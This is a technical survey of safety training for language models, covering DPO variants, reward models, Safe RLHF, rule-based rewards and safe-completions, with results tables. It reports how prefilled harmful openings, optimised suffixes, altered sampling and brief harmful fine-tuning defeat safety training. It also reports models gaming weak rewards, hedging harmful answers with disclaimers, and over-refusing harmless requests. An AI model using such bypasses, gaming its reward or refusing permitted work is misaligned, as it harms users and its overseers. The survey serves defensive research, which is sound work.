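Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that on harmful answers, released safety-trained Llama and Gemma models differed from their base models much more in the first few tokens than in later ones. The opening words largely determine the rest of the answer. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer was started for it with an apology and a refusal. When the safety-trained version was given the first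 five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People don't write example answers that begin to help with a crime and then stop. In RL, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is rarely penalized for continuing a harmful opening, because it rarely produces one.

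Qi and colleagues' remedy uses the rejected response as context. They took 256 triplets, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal, and half of the time placed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. They then used SFT to train the model to produce the refusal from that point. This safety loss had a weight of 20%. The other 80% went to the loss on ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its usefulness.

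| Share of harmful answers, Llama 2 7B Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on general requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training examples are incoherent as text because they break off mid-sentence to refuse, but the model evidently learns something from them that carries over to attacks without a harmful opening.

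Shallow training is also easy to undo. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the original model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. For companies that let customers fine-tune their models, Qi and colleagues propose a loss that strongly discourages changes to the first five tokens of a response. After a full run on the harmful examples, the rate was 4.6% with this loss, compared with 88.9% with standard SFT.

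Later work has looked for depth without broken-off examples. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* keeps the DPO loss but orders the triplets:

1. The untrained model answers each prompt, and a text encoder measures whether its answer is closer to the safe response or the unsafe one. The closer it is to the unsafe one, the harder the triplet.
2. The triplets go into three groups, from easiest to hardest.
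3. DPO runs on each group in turn, starting with its easiest triplets and gradually admitting harder ones.
4. After each group, the trained model becomes the new reference model.

The paper compares this with standard DPO on three open models whose built-in refusals had been removed. Between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe responses, the new method lowered each token's log-probability by an average of 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The success rate of attacks that supply a harmful opening fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B and from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama 3 8B. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 23.5% to 9.9%.

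Updating the reference model lets the final model move further from where it began, which could by itself strengthen the effect. The order of the triplets also seems to matter, since an older method that updates the reference but shuffles the triplets within each group did worse on every model.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) starts from evidence that models still detect harm deep in an answer. It inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into a half-written response and reads the model's hidden states there. A linear classifier can use these states to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation gets clearer as the answer gets longer. The states at the answer's last token give a much weaker signal. Models may therefore already have the knowledge that Qi and colleagues tried to train into later tokens, without it affecting what they write next.

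### SafeDPO

The methods so far use only the ranking of the two responses. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses a safety flag on each response. Its goal is the most helpful model that stays close to the reference model and gives every unsafe response zero probability.

Their solution replaces the helpfulness score of each unsafe response with minus infinity. In the formula for π*, e^(−∞) is zero, so the best policy is the reference model with the unsafe responses removed and the safe ones reweighted by helpfulness. Under these scores, a safe response always beats an unsafe one, and helpfulness decides between two safe ones. Two unsafe responses need no comparison because neither should ever appear. A developer can therefore obtain the right comparisons by editing the dataset:

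| More helpful response | Less helpful response | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Keeps the order |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the two |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards the pair |

Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss on the edited pairs equals the loss for the constrained problem, provided the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability for every prompt. The proof concerns the ideal solution, but a real DPO run uses a limited number of pairs and stops early, and nothing in the loss prevents likelihood displacement.

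Subtracting an optional offset, Δ, from the margin of pairs with one safe and one unsafe response strengthens their training signal. With a margin of 1.2 and Δ at 2, the adjusted margin is −0.8, so the loss rises from 0.26 to 1.17 and the gradient triples. Values of Δ from 0 to 20 all gave high safety, but 50 reduced helpfulness.

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and tested it on XSTest, along with several alternatives:

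| Method | Safe answers to unsafe prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF (RL with a reward model and a cost model) | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

The second row shows how much the swap contributes. Removing the bad pairs also removes those in which people found a harmful answer more helpful, which can teach a model to give up helpfulness for safety. SafeDPO instead keeps these pairs and swaps their labels, so that the safe answer becomes the preferred one.

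The last column shows the drawback, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the hard constraint, since a model that must never answer unsafely becomes cautious near the boundary. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, each with a helpful answer and an over-refusal, could counteract this, because SafeDPO keeps the more helpful of two safe responses as chosen. Human raters also found SafeDPO less helpful in general. On 100 test questions, it scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, close to Safe RLHF, while the SFT model both started from scored 0.43 and 0.868.

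### Constrained DPO and average harm

Constrained DPO, which Liu, Sun and Zheng proposed in 2024, belongs to a family of methods that limit average harm instead of forbidding each unsafe response. Kim and colleagues describe these methods as maximising helpfulness while keeping the expected cost of a response below a set limit, where a positive cost means the response is unsafe. The methods therefore need labels from which cost can be estimated, and often a separate cost model or several training stages.

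A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful answers. If 90 answers have a cost of −1 and ten have a cost of +5, the average is −0.4, which is below a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful.

Limiting the average cost amounts to subtracting a penalty, λ × cost, from the helpfulness score, with λ large enough to meet the limit. The penalty makes harmful responses less likely but does not rule them out. SafeDPO is the extreme case, in which the penalty for an unsafe response grows without bound.

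The softer limit may explain why related methods refuse less. Kim and colleagues tested two released models from the same family, SACPO and P-SACPO, but not constrained DPO itself. The two models answered 86% and 84.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts safely, with over-refusal rates of 2.4% and 1.2%. Other researchers trained these models, so the comparison with SafeDPO is less controlled than the others.

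### Bi-factorial preference optimisation

SafeDPO treats every surviving pair as a simple win. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, instead give each pair a number for how far apart its responses should be. Their method, BFPO, needs the same labels as SafeDPO, and the flags can come from a safety classifier. The number is

g = 1.5 × (1 if the more helpful response is safe) − 0.5 × (1 if the less helpful response is safe) − α

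With α at 0.5, this gives four values:

| More helpful | Less helpful | g |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A negative value means that training should favour the less helpful response. BFPO thus uses pairs of unsafe responses, which SafeDPO discards, and pushes the model towards the less helpful response in each pair, even though that response is still harmful.

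The loss is (d − g/τ)², where d is the bracketed term in the DPO loss with the more helpful response first, and τ controls the size of the target, g/τ. If τ is 0.1, the target for a safe response against a less helpful unsafe one is 10. In the example at the start of this section, d is 12, so BFPO would slightly narrow the gap, while DPO would keep widening it. But the row with +2 and −10 still has the same loss as the row with −3 and −15, so the target limits the gap but doesn't rule out displacement.

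Zhang, Torr and colleagues prove that BFPO has the same best solution as RL with a particular combined reward for helpfulness and safety. They then trained Mistral, an open model, with several methods:

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data | 11.0 | 62.9 |
| DPO, safety data | 4.3 | 96.9 |
| DPO, both datasets mixed | 14.7 | 39.7 |
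| IPO | 13.2 | 89.8 |
| BFPO | 13.3 | 95.2 |

The DPO model was less safe when trained on both helpfulness and safety data than on helpfulness data alone, probably because the two datasets conflicted. IPO, an older variant that also uses a squared loss but gives every pair the same target, came within six points of BFPO. Much of BFPO's improvement over DPO may therefore come from the squared loss, and the rest from its four target values.

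### Suan

*Suan* attributes over-refusal and loss of quality to how DPO distributes its gradient. DPO weights a pair by how far its margin has moved from the reference model's, so it can keep widening the margin on a pair that the model already ranks correctly. The paper also argues that measuring change only through the margin is a poor substitute for the KL penalty and allows likelihood displacement.

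Suan splits the loss into two parts:

loss = −ln σ(ln π(y⁺|x) − ln π(y⁻|x) + τ) + β × Σ ln cosh(½ ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)))

The first part compares the two responses' current probabilities, without the reference model, and gives little weight to pairs already in the right order. The second part adds a penalty for each response whose probability moves away from the reference model's, in either direction. The two penalties sum to 4.7 for the earlier changes of +2 and −10, and to 7.7 for −3 and −15, so Suan penalizes the second case more. In training curves for Gemma 2, the likelihood of chosen responses declined markedly under DPO and SafeDPO but not under Suan.

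The paper tests the methods on eight open base models, after SFT on ordinary instructions. Averaging its results over the eight models gives:

| Method | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Over-refusal (OR-Bench) | Helpfulness, 1–5 (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

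HarmBench contains harmful requests, OR-Bench contains harmless requests that sound harmful, and AlpacaEval contains general requests. Suan refuses about as rarely as IPO and is much safer than IPO, but it is less safe than DPO. Its attack success rate was higher than DPO's in 31 of 32 comparisons across four safety benchmarks and eight models. A developer might still choose Suan if they can accept more harmful answers than with DPO in return for far fewer needless refusals.

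Suan may not train the model out of some unsafe answers because they are long. The raw probability of a response shrinks with every token, so a short refusal is usually more probable than a long harmful answer before training starts, and such a pair produces almost no gradient.

The figures for the older methods depend heavily on the set-up, so a ranking from one training recipe is weak evidence about how the methods would rank under another. *Suan* reports that SafeDPO badly damaged helpfulness, while Kim and colleagues found it competitive with other safety methods. Kim and colleagues first trained their model on PKU-SafeRLHF responses with SFT, so it had already seen that kind of text before DPO began. *Suan*'s models had no such preparation. Over-refusal under plain DPO varies even more. *Suan* measured an average of 25% on XSTest, but *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* found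 it at or near zero, using strictly filtered triplets, models that already followed instructions and a learning rate four times lower.

### DOG-DPO

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) selects which pairs to train on and leaves the loss unchanged. Selection methods usually score each pair separately and keep those with the highest scores. According to the paper, the pairs kept this way can all be excellent but redundant.

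DOG-DPO represents each pair by the difference between the hidden states of its chosen and rejected responses, which approximates the direction in which the pair would push the model. It finds the main directions in the largest dataset, then adds those specific to each of the other datasets. A greedy search then selects a subset of pairs, using the determinant of a similarity matrix to favor large differences in varied directions. For two pairs of equal strength with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k². This is 1 for unrelated pairs, 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9, and 0 for duplicates, so the search gains nothing by adding a duplicate.

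The researchers selected 30,000 of 259,000 pairs from five datasets (11.6%) and trained Llama 3.2 3B with ordinary DPO:

| Training pairs | Attacks resisted | Truthfulness and toxicity tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 52.5% |
| 30,000 at random | 81.1% | 54.1% |
| 30,000 selected with a reward model | 96.0% | 55.9% |
| 30,000 selected by DOG-DPO | 96.6% | 57.6% |
| All 259,000 | 97.7% | 60.3% |

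DOG-DPO's advantage over reward-model selection is small here but grows to ten percentage points with 10,000 pairs. Gemma 3 1B resisted 77.3% of attacks when trained on the subset, compared with 74.4% when trained on the full data. Selecting the subset and training on it took less than a sixth of the time needed to train on the full data.

Variety accounts for much of the gain. When the search used only the size of the differences, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 10.5% to 25.5%. Like Razin and colleagues' filter, DOG-DPO favours pairs with clearly different responses. The researchers compared DOG-DPO with other ways of selecting data, but not with SafeDPO, BFPO or Suan, so it is unclear whether good selection makes a new loss unnecessary, though the two could also be combined.

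### Settings

β is usually 0.1, as in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. To reach a margin of 1.2, the gap between the two log-probability changes must be 12 at that setting, 120 at β = 0.01 and only 1.2 at β = 1. A small β thus lets the model travel much further before the loss levels off. In *Suan*'s tests on Llama 3.1, DPO at 0.01 produced such poor text that its attack success rate no longer meant anything, and earlier work that the paper cites found weaker results at 1 and above.

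The right number of epochs (passes through the data) depends on the model and the learning rate. *Suan* used one epoch. The curriculum experiments used five, except with Yi-1.5-9B, which was trained for four per group because the fifth slightly damaged its answers. Saving the model after each epoch lets a developer go back to an earlier version if this happens.

An SFT term adds γ × (−ln π(y⁺|x)) to the DPO loss, where γ is its weight. This distinguishes the two cases in the opening example that DPO treats alike. With γ at 0.1, the loss is 0.5 higher when the refusal's log-probability falls by 3 than when it rises by 2. The term protects against displacement with little extra compute, but it also trains the model to imitate every chosen response, so the developer should first remove any that are harmful or evasive.

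No one has established what share of a general preference mixture should be safety pairs. Shi and colleagues' even split and the 20% weight in Qi and colleagues' recovery training come from different methods, and neither team reports the best share for DPO. The BFPO experiment also shows that general pairs that reward harmful answers can cancel the effect of the safety pairs, so the share isn't the only thing to adjust. A developer can first apply safety flags to the general data, then do small training runs with, for example, 5%, 15% and 30% safety pairs, and compare harmful compliance and over-refusal across them.

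### Warning signs in the training curves

A developer should plot the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, because the loss alone is not very informative. Accuracy on held-out pairs, the share in which the model favours the chosen response, is also insufficient. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, standard DPO averaged 86.2% accuracy and the ordered version 88.0%, but standard DPO gave more than twice as many harmful answers on outside benchmarks.

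| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected responses both become less likely | Likelihood displacement | Remove pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers, or add an SFT term |
| The loss falls almost to zero within a few steps | Style or authorship gives away the label | Use one generator for both responses |
| The margin grows but sampled answers don't change | The pairs don't resemble what the model writes | Collect failures from the current model |
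| The margin keeps growing while answers get worse | Too much training, or too small a β | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Harmful answers and general quality fall together | Broken text counts as safe | Read the answers before trusting the safety score |
| Only the first few tokens of unsafe responses become less likely | Shallow safety training | Add examples that recover from a harmful opening |

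A fall in the chosen response's likelihood can be harmless if equally good refusals replace it. A developer can check this by sampling answers to the same harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes at every checkpoint, and counting how often the model complies with the harmful prompts or refuses the harmless ones.

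## Reward models and reinforcement learning

DPO can only use responses that exist before training starts. In RL the model writes new ones, so the developer needs a way to score them. The usual way is a reward model trained on the triplets:

1. The developer trains the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. The language model answers a batch of prompts, which can include prompts that have no stored answers.
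3. The reward model scores every answer, and the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model.
4. An update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
5. The updated model answers the next batch.

If the model starts refusing every request about phones halfway through training, the reward model scores those refusals and can penalise them. Whether it penalises them depends on how well it scores text unlike its training triplets.

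### Models that score and models that reason first

A scoring reward model is a language model with a different last layer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) replaced the layer of LLaMA 7B that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Their reward models ranked the responses in 76–78% of test pairs in the same order of helpfulness as people had. A single number takes little compute to produce but includes no explanation, so a developer who sees a bad answer score well can't easily tell why.

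GenRM, the generative reward model that NVIDIA trained partly on its two-sided safety pairs, writes out its reasoning first. It reads the conversation and two candidate responses and discusses the strengths and weaknesses of each. It then gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA started from an open reasoning model with 235 billion parameters and trained it with RL, using this reward:

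reward = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|

Suppose the correct scores for a refusal and a set of steps are 5 and 1, with a ranking of 1. If GenRM outputs 4, 2 and 2, each number is off by one and the reward is −3. NVIDIA also showed GenRM every pair in both orders, so that favouring whichever response came first wouldn't increase its reward.

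When the model in training writes 16 answers to each prompt, comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. NVIDIA reduces this to 16 by arranging the answers in a circle and comparing each one only with the next. Every answer appears once in first position and once in second, and its reward is the average of its two scores. If two answers tie, the ranking score separates them.

This reward made the model's hidden reasoning grow longer and longer, even though GenRM judged only the final answers. NVIDIA added an adjustment that favours shorter reasoning and shorter answers within each group of 16 responses, which cut verbosity by 30% without loss of accuracy. The adjustment could matter for safety, because the shortest answer to a harmful request is often a flat refusal. With NVIDIA's settings, the shortest answer in a group gains half a point over the longest on a five-point scale, which might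 be enough to put a flat refusal above a refusal that offers help.

NVIDIA cites several earlier studies in which generative reward models (GenRMs) generalised better than scoring models and were harder to exploit. It has kept the approach for its largest model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and released that model's GenRM. The model's RL stage includes safety tasks alongside reasoning, coding and chat.

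### How a model exploits a weak reward

RL trains a model to score well on the reward, even where the reward is wrong. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) trained a model to label text and explain the label. A reward based on keyword matching rose almost to its maximum of 1.0 within six training steps, although the explanations had not really become consistent with the labels. A judge's scores stayed lower and followed actual improvement more closely. A safety reward that favored any answer containing "I'm sorry" would have the same flaw as the keyword reward.

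Safe and unsafe response pairs can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report an example from OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They trained a reward model on general helpfulness data plus human-labelled safety comparisons, which made up only 1% of the total. The language model they then trained with this reward model scored perfectly on safety but refused every harmless request in their evaluation set.

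The researchers traced the problem to a shortage of over-refusals, or refusals of harmless prompts, in the data. Annotators had to collect varied responses to each prompt, but the instructions didn't specify how many harmless prompts needed a refusal among their responses, and only a third had one. As a result, the data contained three times as many high-ranked refusals as low-ranked ones, and the reward model scored over-refusals almost the same as helpful answers. After they replaced one response to every harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, the next model no longer refused everything.

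A small gap between the scores for answering and refusing a harmless request is enough to cause over-refusal, because the language model often can't reliably distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose refusing a harmless request lowers the score by 0.1 points and answering a harmful one lowers it by 3. Refusing then gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of harm exceeds 0.1/3.1, or about 3%. If both mistakes lower the score by 3 points, the threshold is 50%. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still train a model to refuse far too much, because RL also depends on the size of the score differences.

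### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues dealt with the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by training two models. A reward model learned from comparisons of helpfulness, and a cost model learned from comparisons of harm. Comparisons alone don't show where harm begins, so the cost model's loss also uses the safe/unsafe flag on each response:

loss = −ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁C₁) − ln σ(s₂C₂)

C₁ is the cost of the more harmful response and C₂ is the cost of the other. Each s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. Suppose an unsafe response that gives steps for reading a partner's messages has a cost of 1.5, and a safe refusal has a cost of −1. The loss is 0.08 + 0.20 + 0.31 = 0.59. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but raises the loss to 2.22, because the safe refusal now has a positive cost. The s labels therefore set the boundary between safe and unsafe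 at a cost of zero.

RL then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every single response, but replaced it with an average because RL can't easily guarantee safety for all possible responses. To enforce the limit, they subtract the cost from the reward with a weight λ:

score = (R − λC) / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the score on a similar scale as λ grows. The weight changes during training:

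ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

λ rises when answers are too harmful on average, so that harm counts for more, and falls once the average cost is below the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight again. The learning rate α controls how fast λ changes. In the second round of training, λ started at 0.5, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3, so an average cost of −1 would raise λ to 0.52 in one step.

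The value of λ can decide which of two answers wins:

| Response | R | C | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: gives the steps | 2 | 1.5 | (2 − 0.3) / 1.2 = 1.42 | (2 − 1.5) / 2 = 0.25 |
| Safe: declines and offers other help | 0.5 | −1 | (0.5 + 0.2) / 1.2 = 0.58 | (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 |

Training favours the steps at λ = 0.2, because they are more helpful, and the refusal at λ = 1. The two scores are equal at λ = 0.6.

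A developer could instead keep the weight fixed. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjustable λ. They also replaced the cost model with an ordinary safety classifier, which reduced harm much less. Such a classifier is trained only on flags, without comparisons that show which of two unsafe answers is worse.

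Over three rounds of labelling and reinforcement learning, the share of harmful responses from an Alpaca model fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the researchers' own test prompts, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. Between rounds, the researchers attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the next round's data. Some of those attacks produced answers that gave harmful information and then criticised it, or that refused while giving it anyway. Such an answer can earn part of the reward for helpfulness while its disclaimers reduce the penalty for harm.

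Later methods mostly change the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model stays within its limit, and seeks one that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model frozen and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

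### Rewards built from written rules

When a developer changes its safety policy, stored comparisons go out of date. Annotators may also follow preferences that aren't in the policy. In one of OpenAI's experiments, where users wrote about self-harm, some annotators favoured responses that gave an American hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. Mu and colleagues therefore put the policy's rules directly into the reward.

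They split the policy into short yes/no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental towards the user" or "complies with at least part of the request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the weighted probabilities are added to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

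Each φ is a probability and each w is a weight. Which statements matter depends on the request. An apology counts in favour of a response to a harmful request and against a response to a harmless one.

No one has to store pairs for a large reward model, but fitting the weights still takes some comparisons. For each prompt, a model wrote four responses to order. A harmful prompt, for instance, got an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. The rules determined their ranking, and the weights came from this loss:

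loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

Suppose the helpfulness model scores the steps at 2.0 and the refusal at 0.5, which gives a loss of 2.5. If the rules subtract 1.5 from the steps' score and add 1.5 to the refusal's, the refusal leads by 1.5 points and the loss is zero. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in minutes, and roughly 300 prompts per category are enough. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grading model's instructions.

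The researchers compared three large models trained with RL. The human-labelled version used the corrected data with the added refusals.

| Reward used in RL | No forbidden content, human evaluation | Harmless requests answered, human evaluation | No forbidden content, unsafe prompts from real chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human-labelled safety comparisons added | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
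| Rules added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

With the rules, the model was slightly less safe but avoided most of the over-refusal. The same grading method produced both the last column and the training reward, which could inflate the rules' score, but grading with Llama Guard 2 gave a similar result of 95.2%.

The result depends on a capable grader. The largest grading model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 43.8%. With weaker graders, safety stayed about the same but over-refusal rose. A developer who uses a weaker grader to save money and checks only safety scores could miss this increase.

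### Safe-completions

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents the reward for GPT-5 as the next step after rule-based rewards, which the company developed for GPT-4. The older approach first determined from the request whether the model should refuse, which works badly when a request has both legitimate and harmful uses. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request and flatly refused the more suspicious-sounding one.

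The newer reward scores what the response contains:

reward = h × s

Here s runs from 0 for a serious violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance with it, and h runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. A response can earn a high h by doing the task or by supporting the user's wider goals, for example with a clear reason for refusing and a useful alternative. In the example about the partner's phone, the scores might be:

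| Response | h | s | h × s | Average of h and s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all the steps | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Declines and helps plan a conversation with the partner | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Helps plan the conversation but hints at how to get in | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Averaging would rank the hint above the flat refusal, with the full steps close behind. Multiplication reduces the reward for the steps to zero, however useful they are. But it still ranks the hint above the flat refusal in this example, so a developer needs to give even partial violations a low s if the policy forbids them.

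Before RL, SFT teaches the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, high-level guidance that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that redirects the user. OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour, which used to be based on whether the user sought instructions for wrongdoing. It is now based on whether the response would make harm materially easier, although the model should still decline if the user states a harmful intention.

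Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Model | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
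| Controlled version, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled version, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence for the reward. Its safety gain is small, and in a larger automated test safety was slightly lower on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness improved more clearly, rising by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4 on malicious requests. But that scale gives a flat refusal 1 and a concrete safe alternative 3, so much of the increase comes from the model learning to offer alternatives, which the reward was designed to encourage.

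Failures also became milder. Among unsafe responses to biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A reward that only checks for refusal gives every harmful answer the same penalty, whereas grading the safety score s on a scale gives less detailed harmful answers a smaller one.

### Safety classifiers as rewards

A developer without detailed rules or a judge can use an existing safety classifier to score responses. This can encourage excessive refusal, because a classifier labels nearly every refusal safe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tests this risk by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with two different rewards. The first uses only the classifier's verdict, and the second adds a penalty for excessive refusal and a signal from WorldPM, a model of general human preferences.

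When the classifier alone provided the reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely high share of prompts, and its score on difficult general requests fell slightly. The combined reward raised safety from about 60% to over 97% and slightly improved that score. WildGuard, a different classifier, measured the safety gain, so the gain did not merely reflect quirks of the classifier used in training.

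*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) reports success with a classifier-only reward for training a model whose output passes through a filter. The reward is |t − 0.5|, where t is the classifier's score, so it is highest when the filter can confidently classify a response as either safe or unsafe. This reward did best for mid-sized models, and adding a helpfulness model was not clearly better. Because a clearly harmful answer receives as much reward as a clear refusal, the result gives little support for using a classifier alone as the reward when the model's output is not filtered.

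Over-refusal can also appear when the reward includes a check for it. In *AUDITPLAN*, Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward based on its final answers, and it refused 15.6% of harmless requests. They then had the model first write a short hidden plan that labeled the kind of threat and stated an intended action. A safe answer earned 2 points if the plan was correct and lost half a point if the plan was wrong, so the model no longer gained reward by refusing a harmless request because of an imagined attack. Over-refusal fell to 2.0%, compared with 11.0% when points for the plan were simply added to the total.

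Those harmless requests came from ordinary conversations, so the figure may be higher on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The main part of the reward also, oddly, gives an unsafe answer with a wrong plan a higher score (0) than a safe answer with a wrong plan (−0.5). Other terms in the reward have to make up the difference.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

A raw score is hard to interpret, because some prompts are much easier than others. Older RL methods, including the one in Safe RLHF, train an additional model called a critic to estimate the score to expect. Group-relative methods instead sample several answers, or rollouts, to the same prompt and compare them with each other:

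advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model answers the question about the partner's messages four times, refusing in three answers and giving the steps in the other. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each refusal has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43 = 0.58, and the answer that gives the steps has an advantage of (0 − 0.75) / 0.43 = −1.73.

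If all four answers pass or all four fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so generating and judging them doesn't change the model. Sampling more answers per prompt makes a mix of passes and failures more likely. A single failure also gets a stronger correction among 16 answers, where its advantage is −3.87, than among four.

NVIDIA tested its SFT model on every task with a checkable answer and removed the tasks the model always passed. It moved from easier tasks to harder ones during training, and when progress levelled off, it retested the improved model on all the tasks. Retesting matters particularly for safety prompts, because a developer who drops a harmless request that the model always answers won't otherwise notice if RL later teaches the model to refuse it.

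### Beam from start to finish

Reflection AI built Beam, its first open-weight model, by training two separate specialists, one for agent and reasoning tasks and one for alignment and safety, and then merging them. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the safety specialist's SFT data. In that specialist's RL stage, safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5% in the overall mixture.

Most of those tasks are single questions. The rest are conversations, jailbreaks and agent tasks, which include dangerous tool calls and instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The prompts range from harmless through ambiguous to harmful, and harmful tasks outnumber harmless ones five to one. Reflection AI dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably after SFT.

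A judge scores each response with a simple rule:

| Request | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answers | Refuses or changes direction |
| Harmful | Refuses or changes direction | Answers |

The judge gets extra context for each type of task. For a jailbreak, it gets the plain request behind the attack, which helps when the attack is written in code or hidden among harmless questions. For an agent task, it gets the earlier turns and a description of the unsafe action, so it doesn't have to infer what the agent should have avoided.

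The rule covers both harmful compliance and over-refusal, but it treats all passing answers as equal. A curt refusal scores as well as one that helps with the underlying worry, whereas under safe-completions it would score lower. The mixture also leans so heavily towards refusal that a model that refused everything would pass five out of six tasks. Mu and colleagues used equal numbers of requests that should be refused and requests that should be answered, and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal when they varied that ratio.

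Reflection AI measured both behaviours after each stage:

| Relative change | Refusal of harmful requests | Answers to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| During RL | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| During the merging of the two specialists | −4.4% | +9.9% |

These are relative changes, so they compound to a 3.5% rise in refusals of harmful requests and a 1.6% fall in answers to harmless requests over both stages. If the released model's rates of 88.9% and 81.5% come from the same test, the safety specialist's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from about 86% to 93% during RL, and its answer rate on harmless requests fell from about 83% to 74%.

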